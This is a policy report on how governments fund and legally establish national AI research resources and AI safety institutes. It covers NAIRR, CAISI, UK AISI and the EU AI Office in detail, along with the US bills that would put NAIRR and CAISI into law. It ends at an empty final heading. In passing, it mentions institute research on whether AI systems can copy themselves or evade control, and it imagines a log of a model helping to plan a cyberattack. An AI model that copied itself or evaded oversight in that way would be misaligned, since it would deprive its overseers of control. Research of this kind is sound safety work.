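# How governments fund and legally establish national AI research resources and AI safety institutes

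## What national AI research resources and AI safety institutes do

A national AI research resource is a pool of computing power, data, models and training that a government supports and opens to researchers. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The best-known American and British examples date from 2023 and 2024. By then a few companies led the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Few university scientists could afford to work on models that large, and officials had little independent means of judging their dangers. Governments offered the scientists shared computing and hired people to test the models for officials.

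### Compute and why AI research needs so much of it

Compute means processing power. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and analysts often measure it in chip-hours, one hour of work by one chip, with Nvidia's H100 as a common reference chip. Developers use compute first for training. They pass a very large amount of text or other data through the model in batches, and after each batch a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. The compute needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes about four times the compute.

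A trained model still uses chips, because every answer requires a new calculation through its parameters, and a model that works for hours on one task repeats that calculation many times. Research requires further computing. A scientist testing whether a new training method works has to train models with and without it, often at several sizes, and compare them.

Industry spends the most on AI. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the four companies' combined capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. Some of that went to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total is far larger than any university's budget. Ambitious questions therefore "may exceed the resources of an individual laboratory or institution", as Bruch (2026) writes for the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

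The need for compute also reaches well beyond computer science. In a study for the British government, the consultancy Technopolis searched five years of academic publications for fields with growing use of compute, or at least growing reference to AI. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the arts and humanities rose most, by more than 200 per cent. A mention of AI in a paper is a loose proxy for chip-hours, and a field with a low starting point can grow very fast in percentage terms. Still, the result suggests that people who don't build models might also want a share of a public pool.

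### A researcher who needs chips

Researchers in the United States can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) for access to computing time, models, data and educational tools instead of money. For example, a university group testing how well AI handles physical tasks might have to run models repeatedly on increasingly difficult knots to see which ones they can untie, but its department may have only a few suitable chips. Requests go through a monthly allocation cycle rather than a grant competition, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on a commercial site about research funding.

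A group whose request is approved uses computers owned by another organization, such as a federally funded supercomputer or a company's cloud service. NAIRR staff run the portal researchers use to access these computers, and they train and support users. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project in which researchers found that AI does well on simple knot-untying tasks but gets worse as the knots become more complex. They presented the work at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a major annual AI conference.

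That example is fairly typical of what a research resource produces, which is a published finding and some people who now know how to do this kind of work. The researchers and their students benefit first, but companies can also read the papers and hire the students. It is harder to establish how much of the work depended on the public pool. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research and leads NAIRR, says only that the activities "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue".

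Britain has a counterpart, the AI Research Resource, which began with two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The consultancy London Economics evaluated its first phase for the government. According to Salmon's account of that evaluation, 43 universities ran 414 projects on the machines, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users had some reason to overstate these benefits because they had received the computing for free. The project count is more reliable, but it measures use rather than benefit.

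NAIRR originated in a presidential order of October 2023. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the order gave the agency 90 days to launch a pilot with partner agencies, and the pilot opened in January 2024. It was due to end in January 2026. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center to run the programme. GovExec (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of the agency's AI research infrastructure, but the award that funds the center, $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, lasts only five years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch and more than 25 private-sector partners.

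### A developer with an unreleased model

A safety institute deals mainly with companies. Developers let government staff examine new models before release, and in the United States and Britain they do so under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice, names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners of the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic had entered partnerships in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both partnerships continue on renegotiated terms.

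The testers then look for dangerous abilities and weak defences. The research questions of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) include how much a system can assist with cyber attacks and how well its safety features prevent misuse. The institute also studies whether systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Developers can use the results to fix weaknesses before launch, and officials get an assessment of the model that does not come from its seller. The public benefits indirectly, if someone acts on the findings.

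Developers publish some of the findings in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its models Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer vulnerabilities but doesn't prove it, because the companies decide what goes into the cards and may have left out findings that CAISI gave them.

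Neither federal officials nor AI companies have a legal duty to heed CAISI, Transformer notes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. But the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations apparently had little influence on it.

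CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), shifted its focus more towards the potential of commercial AI while keeping its work on safety and vulnerabilities. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order covers only non-statutory documents and keeps the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies still use both terms,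 according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The center's news listings still use the initials CAISI, which remain the most convenient label for the body under all three names.

CAISI's work extends beyond safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center also assesses foreign systems. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, CAISI could examine it without an agreement with the developer. The center also represents US interests abroad against regulation of American technology that Washington considers burdensome. It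 receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

UK AISI opened in the same month as the American institute and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that the government scrapped that department in July 2026 and merged its responsibilities into a new business department. The institute presumably moved too, though its website still carried the old department's name at the end of November, when the directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible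 for AI, said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has "over a hundred" technical experts on its staff.

### What the two kinds of body share

NAIRR, which gives academics access to computing power, and CAISI, which tests companies' AI systems for dangers, depend on much of the same political support. NAIRR is led by NSF, and CAISI is part of NIST. The House science committee handles legislation on both agencies, and the same annual spending bill funds them, along with the Commerce and Justice Departments. Supporters of the two programs therefore ask many of the same legislators for help, often in the same weeks, and to some extent compete for the same money.

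UK AISI has priority access to computing in the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputing programme, which the institute values at more than £1.5 billion. The institute needs chips for much the same reason universities do, and this access saves it from having to build its own facilities or rent everything from the companies whose models it tests.

Both kinds of body also work with those companies. GovExec lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's private partners. OpenAI and Microsoft, which help supply NAIRR, have also agreed to let CAISI test their models. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may be acting as a good citizen or trying to gain favour with the body that tests its models.

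The dependence matters more for safety institutes than for NAIRR, because CAISI and UK AISI supply judgements, which lose value if readers suspect that the tester depended too much on the company to risk offending it. NAIRR supplies resources, and a donated chip does the same arithmetic whoever gave it. A donor can still influence research by choosing what to offer, but the researcher publishes her own results. Officials can also count the hours and projects NAIRR supports and see whether a queue is forming. An institute's judgement is much harder to measure. If it reports no serious danger in a year, the models may have been safe, or the testers may have missed a danger, or found one and been unable to say so.

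In practice, the roles overlap. UK AISI also does its own research, gives out more than £15 million in grants and publishes free testing software, so some university scientists deal with it as a funder or a source of tools rather than as an examiner.

### Three questions about any such body

Each body's prospects depend on how it was established, what funds it and who else is involved, regardless of what it supplies.

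A president or minister can usually create an institution by decision much faster than a legislature can pass an act. An act also takes longer to undo, while a successor can change an institution created by decision as quickly as it was set up. CAISI, for example, has had three names in about three years without Congress voting on any of them, and Transformer notes that its current responsibilities have no basis in statute.

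A body can be legally established but have very little money, or have funding this year with no promise of any for the next. NSF has committed to NAIRR's operations center for five years. CAISI relies on a yearly allocation and is currently supplementing it with a loan from another government fund.

NAIRR and CAISI depend on companies and on their political superiors. Companies provide some of NAIRR's resources and all of the unreleased models that CAISI tests. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics of this arrangement fear that somebody will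 soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others in the same report, published by ABC News, think that CAISI might get more attention, and perhaps a larger budget, if it were closer to the president.

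## Creating a public AI body by executive decision or by statute

A government can create an AI body by executive decision, run it as a programme under an agency's existing powers, or ask the legislature to pass a statute for it. The choice determines who can later rename the body, change its work or close it, and how quickly. The first two routes often overlap, because a president or minister who announces a new body is usually telling an agency to use powers it already has.

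### The legal routes

A president or minister can create a public AI body by executive decision, as a unit inside the part of government he or she already runs. A US president usually does this through an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. US department heads can do it without an executive order, by deciding internally and announcing the decision, as British ministers do. The person who made the decision, or a superior or successor, can rename the unit, change its work or close it. Any of this can happen within days.

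However, the president cannot use an order to give a unit money or powers that Congress has not granted. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces the main federal AI statute and related presidential orders, including the standard clauses that end an order. Under these clauses, agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a university that relied on a unit created this way could not sue to keep it open.

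An agency can also start a programme under its general powers. The legislature has already given the agency a broad purpose and powers to pursue it, such as making grants and signing contracts, and the agency's head decides how to use them. The head can rename or redirect the programme by issuing new rules or a new call for proposals, and can end it by letting the awards run out. Setting up a programme usually takes months because staff have to write the call, judge the applicants and agree terms with the winners.

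Signed awards give such a programme only limited protection. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began terminating grants en masse in April 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, had judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the cancelled grants funded AI work, including deepfake detection.

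Creating a body by dedicated statute takes the longest. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. After that, only another act can abolish the body or change a name or duty set by the statute. The executive still decides whatever the statute leaves open, which may include who directs the body and which priorities come first.

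Passing a statute can be slow even when a proposal has support in both parties. Sponsors first introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to put NAIRR into law, in July 2023, but it got no further than the Senate commerce committee in that Congress. Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced it on 29 April 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by the end of December. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can often legislate in less than a year, but the next majority can repeal the act just as quickly.

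### How NAIRR outlived its executive order

President Biden directed NSF to launch the NAIRR pilot in Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. NSF had by then been running the pilot for a year, and NAIRR continued. The revocation withdrew the instruction to launch the pilot but did not affect the powers NSF had used to do so.

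Those powers come from the National Science Foundation Act of 1950, as amended. Congress directed NSF to support scientific research and to foster the use of computers in research and education. It also allowed the agency to make contracts and "other arrangements" with outside organizations, including other federal agencies, and to accept donated funds for its general purposes. NSF used this authority in the mid-1980s to fund a group of national supercomputer centers, including the San Diego center that now helps run NAIRR's operations. NSF could probably have started the pilot without the president's order, which added a deadline and told other agencies to help.

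In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to plan a NAIRR, but it did not create the resource itself. In January 2023 the task force recommended building one, and Biden's order required NSF to pilot it.

Standing powers made it possible for NAIRR to survive, but NSF had the same legal authority for the grants it terminated in 2025. The difference seems to have been political. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported NAIRR and, GovExec reports, gave it the job of building more partnerships between government and companies. An administration that disliked NAIRR could have wound it down without asking Congress.

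News reports disagree about whether NAIRR is permanent because NSF has made an administrative commitment to it, but no act requires it to exist. MeriTalk wrote in the spring of 2026 that the pilot still had no permanent status. GovExec called it permanent after NSF promised "a sustained national capability" in September. That promise does not bind a future director, who could narrow NAIRR, rename it or decline to renew the operations center's award.

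### CAISI and its political superiors

The American safety institute began in a similar way. Biden's order gave NIST, the standards agency, the job of writing guidelines for testing AI. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, but the order did not establish it. NIST already had statutory authority to develop measurement methods and voluntary standards, and Congress had added duties on AI in the 2020 act, including work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. So when Trump revoked the order, NIST still had a legal basis for most of what the institute did.

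The institute's name and mission had no statutory protection, though the change to CAISI in 2025 was smaller in practice than the new name suggested. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the center in law, said in early 2026 that it had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, MeriTalk reported. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, supported giving CAISI a statute but said the center should focus on standards. Standards work is narrower than testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and without a statute officials could simply direct the center to shift towards it.

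They could also change how it works with companies. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the center renegotiated its earlier testing partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives.

In 2026 political officials intervened more directly. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. According to the department's account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials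 asked Burns to resign after the White House realized where he had worked. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and who made the decision, but they agree that the department picked him and replaced him almost at once. No statute gave him a fixed term or required anyone to justify the change.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News.

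In May, the department removed the section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, Transformer reports. But two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that testing continued.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and security, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026) three days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes its main aims as protecting government systems from AI-enabled risks and working with companies on AI security. The order also gave other agencies work that overlapped with that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to create a classified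 process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyber operations. These officials would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some people in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

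The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but members of Congress treated the halt as real. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted that the NSA should have a role and asked them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. ABC News reports that Congress was still asking about the halt in August.

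On 17 July, however, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with a chart comparing leading Chinese and American models. The center is also seeking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what people can do. ABC News's statement that the center has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The halt seems to apply mainly to detailed findings about American companies' models, which the public cannot examine before release.

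In September, Trump indirectly changed the center's name again through an order the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). How agencies applied it shows the limits of an executive order. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, describe an internal cable that extended the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language. The order did not bind the states either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies the next day to keep writing "artificial intelligence", as Giella reports.

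CAISI's name is not set by statute, but the Defense Department's is, so Trump's September 2025 order could add "Department of War" only as a secondary title. A bill to put CAISI into law cleared the House science committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Britain's institute and the statute it was promised

UK AISI has no statute of its own either. Ministers created it from a task force they had formed earlier in 2023 and later renamed it, both without a vote in Parliament. The institute is legally part of a government department, so it had no separate legal existence when the government abolished its parent department in 2026. A minister could replace its leaders or stop its reports about as easily as American officials did at CAISI.

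British ministers have so far used that freedom mostly to build up the institute. Transformer attributes the institute's greater influence partly to its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. The AI Security Institute advertises "long-term resourcing commitments" and the backing of the prime minister's office. These advantages depend on goodwill, which a new government could withdraw. Still, the comparison with CAISI suggests that a weak legal position makes interference easy but does not make it likely.

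The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto went further, proposing binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim more cautiously in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

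Neither of the changes Kyle promised had taken effect by late 2026. Parliament could enact one without the other, by making testing compulsory and leaving the institute under a minister, or by making the institute independent and leaving testing voluntary.

### The EU AI Office and four other institutes

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), set up the AI Office inside its own digital department by executive decision in January 2024. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force that August and gave the Office its main responsibilities. These include supervising general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most chatbots.

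This task comes with much stronger powers than those of CAISI or UK AISI. The Commission can demand technical documents from a developer and evaluate its model, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the danger or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to use these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

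But the powers legally belong to the Commission, because the Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the Office. The Commission can therefore reorganize the Office or change its leadership without new legislation. To remove the tasks themselves, it would have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the Act.

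Elsewhere, governments have mostly attached their institutes to an existing department, agency or laboratory. The table shows each institute's arrangement at launch and, for South Korea, a later statute.

| Country | Launch | Where the institute sits | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Government decision, with no act of its own |
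| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that houses its secretariat | Government decision, with no act of its own; the host agency has a statute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Government decision; since January 2026 also a clause in the AI Framework Act |
| India | Announced January 2025 | A network of institutions under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry | Government decision, with no act of its own |

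South Korea is the partial exception. Its AI Framework Act recognizes a safety institute, but provides only that the science minister "may" operate one. The minister therefore clearly has the authority to run an institute, but a later minister who closed it would not obviously break the law.

### What a statute can fix

To compare these cases, it helps to separate four things a statute can do. It can require a body to exist. It can give the body duties, such as testing certain models or reporting once a year. It can give the body powers over companies, such as a right to see a model before release. And it can protect the body's independence from ministers, for example by giving its head a fixed term or requiring the body to publish its findings whether or not the government likes them.

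An agency's statutory duties do not guarantee that a particular unit within it will exist. Congress assigned the 2020 AI duties to NIST as a whole, so NIST could close CAISI, move the work to another office and still comply with the law. Similarly, Congress established NSF and directed it to support research, but this did not protect the individual grants that NSF cancelled in 2025.

Powers over companies can also belong to a different office from the one with technical expertise. The Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and Fable under a separate statute, while CAISI, in the same department, had no power to block anything. In Europe, the Commission has both the evaluators and the power to fine companies. Its political leaders control both, so that power gives the AI Office no independence from the Commission.

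A public body can be independent without having any power over companies. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's economic forecaster, cannot give orders to companies. It is a useful comparison because, like an AI safety institute, it produces technical judgements that ministers may find awkward. The chancellor created it by executive decision in May 2010, and Parliament established it in law the following year. The act requires it to publish its forecasts and gives it "complete discretion" in how it does its work. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair.

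None of the safety institutes here has comparable protection. The events of 2026 show that the American center had little legal independence, although ABC News calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Congress would also find independence harder to provide than Parliament did. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president, and a safety institute with one powerful director could face the same objection. A duty to publish findings would avoid that problem because it would limit what officials can do with the findings without restricting the president's power to dismiss anyone.

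## What the US bills would put into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved two bills. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would do the same for CAISI. Both votes were 29 to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, a list of the day's votes and amendments.

Despite those votes, the bills would give NAIRR and CAISI only limited protection. NSF would have to establish NAIRR only if the NSF director judged the pilot a success, and CAISI's statute would expire after five years. Two broader proposals, a Senate bill and a House draft, would also put CAISI into law, and the House draft would give it a role in regulating companies.

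### The CREATE AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the CAISI bill, introduced H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, in March 2025 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. As introduced, the bill would have given NSF one year from enactment to establish NAIRR. In June 2026 the House Science Committee replaced the entire text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). The new version has no deadline and requires NSF's director to establish NAIRR only if the director determines that the pilot "is successful".

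The bill does not define success, so a director who disliked the programme could decline to make the finding. NSF would then have no duty to establish NAIRR. That seems unlikely while NSF promises to sustain it. Once a director had set NAIRR up under the act, a successor would find it much harder to close.

Both versions put NAIRR under NSF but differ on who oversees it. Under the 2025 text, a subcommittee of federal agencies chaired by the White House science director would have approved NAIRR's operating plan, reviewed its budget and measured its performance every year. An NSF office with at least three full-time employees would have overseen it day to day. The committee removed both from the bill. NSF's director would now oversee NAIRR in coordination with an existing interagency committee on AI, and "may" choose a nongovernmental organization by competition to operate it. The San Diego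 Supercomputer Center already does much of the work of operating NAIRR.

The simpler structure makes it clearer who is responsible, but it weakens outside scrutiny. The 2025 text provided for a periodic independent assessment. In the committee's version, the operator publishes an annual report on NAIRR's performance, so it would largely be evaluating itself.

Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could use NAIRR if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit institution, a federal agency or a federally funded research center. Small businesses would qualify only if they had received federal funding. Large technology companies would not automatically qualify, though NSF and the White House science office could add other kinds of users. An eligible institution also "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China, Russia, Iran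 and North Korea. Read literally, that could exclude New York University, which has a campus in Shanghai.

NSF would have to provide computing, data, software, models, teaching materials and testbeds, which are facilities for testing systems under controlled conditions. The bill sets no minimum for any of them, so a NAIRR with only a few hundred chips would comply.

NSF would set up a process for accepting private in-kind contributions, meaning goods or services such as cloud credits instead of money. It would also have to look for partners in industry, universities and civil society, and review NAIRR's resources for problems with privacy, safety, ethics and civil rights. NSF would report publicly on these resources, but only by category. A reader might learn that cloud companies had given computing time without learning which companies, how much they gave or on what conditions.

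The committee's text does not authorize a sum for NAIRR. An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets how much Congress may provide for it, while the money comes from a separate law, an appropriation. NSF would have to pay for NAIRR from its general budget unless Congress set money aside in a spending bill. Other agencies, including the Energy Department and NIST, could help "as practicable and appropriate". NSF could also charge users fees and keep the income. It would have to offer some free access, but would decide how much based on its appropriations, expected costs and demand. It could therefore legally reduce researchers' free computing time if appropriations fell.

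Funding may also have been the main difference between the 2025 bill and its 2023 predecessor. The two were similar apart from one important new section, according to the Computing Research Association's post *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). That section was probably the bill's last, "NAIRR funding". The committee's 2026 version has no such section.

The Senate has its own CREATE AI Act, S. 4441, from Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker. Its supporters include Indiana University and three technology trade groups. The bill's stated purposes include "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). The House committee's text does not include those words among NAIRR's purposes,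 and it dropped an earlier aim of supporting the testing and evaluation of AI systems. Under that text, researchers could still use NAIRR for such work, but NSF would have no specific duty to encourage it.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, would more firmly require the body to exist. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, still abbreviated CAISI, inside NIST. President Trump replaced the body's name by order in September, but a president could no longer do so once the name was in statute.

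The director would have to set up a process for developers to enter voluntary testing agreements. Under these agreements, the center could run classified or unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The center would also assess foreign systems, compare American and rival capabilities, and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. CAISI already does much of this work. The bill would require the center to do it, but developers could still refuse to take part because the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

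CAISI's director would get a place in any policy process on AI that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This might have mattered in June 2026, when Trump gave the Treasury Secretary and two security agencies the job of measuring models' cyber abilities, because the director could have cited a statutory right to attend. However, the director would not get a vote, and an outsider probably could not enforce the right to attend in court.

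The bill does little else to protect the center's independence. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a director with suitable experience, but the director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. Officials could therefore replace a director as abruptly as they replaced Collin Burns in April 2026. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so officials could order a pause in public reports, as they reportedly did that June, without clearly breaking the law.

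The bill also lets the center pay some scientists and engineers more than ordinary federal scales allow, up to the vice president's salary, but limits the number to 15. The limit applies to everyone the Secretary appoints "under this subsection", which also includes the power to appoint ordinary staff. Read literally, the limit could hold the whole center to 15 new appointments. Committee members seem to have understood it more narrowly, since Roll Call describes it as a cap on "critical technical experts". Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right number.

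#### Confidential information

Information that a company gives the center would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. For example, if a developer gave CAISI a log in which its model helped to plan a cyberattack, California could not use the log to regulate the developer, although it could act on evidence it had gathered itself.

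The argument for this clause is that companies have little reason to volunteer evidence that officials can use against them. The drawback is that the government might know about a danger and be unable to act on what it knows. The clause covers information that a company "shared with or provided to" the director, but it is unclear whether that includes results that CAISI's own staff produce by testing the company's model. If it does, a developer in Anthropic's position could challenge export controls like those of June 2026 by arguing that the Commerce Department had relied on protected information.

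### What the committee changed

The substitute makes several substantive changes to the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, although the committee's list of amendments describes them as "conforming and technical changes".

The introduced bill focused on "covered frontier systems" and let NIST's head and the center's director define the term. The substitute refers to "covered artificial intelligence systems", which it ties to national or economic security instead of to the frontier, so a small model that was unusually good at designing toxins could fall within the definition. The center would have to define the term in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Involving more agencies could delay or narrow the definition.

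The committee also removed the center's duty to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, and its duty to consult AI developers first. It added a clause putting the center's publications through NIST's usual internal review, as far as practicable. Review by scientists could protect the center's findings from political editing, but it could also give officials another chance to delay them. The substitute limits voluntary testing agreements to organizations outside "foreign adversary" countries and drops a statement that the section gives no regulatory authority to any other federal or state body.

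Members then adopted three amendments to the substitute by voice vote. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added work on standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, added research on explaining how models reach their outputs. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, directed the center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research. Foushee withdrew a proposal for assessments of child safety.

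Both texts also contain a drafting error. The new section creates a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but its entry in the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

### Twenty million dollars and a five-year limit

The bill authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from FY2027 to FY2032, or $120 million over six years. A US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends. Under a sunset clause, the section expires five years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

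The funding authorization and the section itself would probably end on different dates. If the president signed the bill on 15 December 2026, the section would expire on 15 December 2031, about eleven weeks into FY2032, but Congress would have authorized funding for the center for that full year. The two would end together only if the president signed on 30 September 2027. If the president signed later, the section would outlast the authorization. The sixth year of funding may be a margin in case Congress acts late.

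If the section expired, NIST could keep the center open under its general powers, as it does now, but the center would lose its statutory duties, its place in White House discussions and its special pay authority. Companies might worry more about their confidential information, because the bill has no clause that preserves the special protection after the section ends, although general rules on trade secrets would still apply.

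Committee members were unhappy with the center's funding. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for it for FY2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that members would have a better idea of the right sum when the bill was ready for the House floor. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin suggested that funding should "perhaps be higher" than the amendments proposed, but warned against setting it in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew a separate amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. The unanimous vote therefore shows that members agreed CAISI should have a statute, but they had postponed the dispute over how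 much funding it should receive.

### Two broader proposals for CAISI

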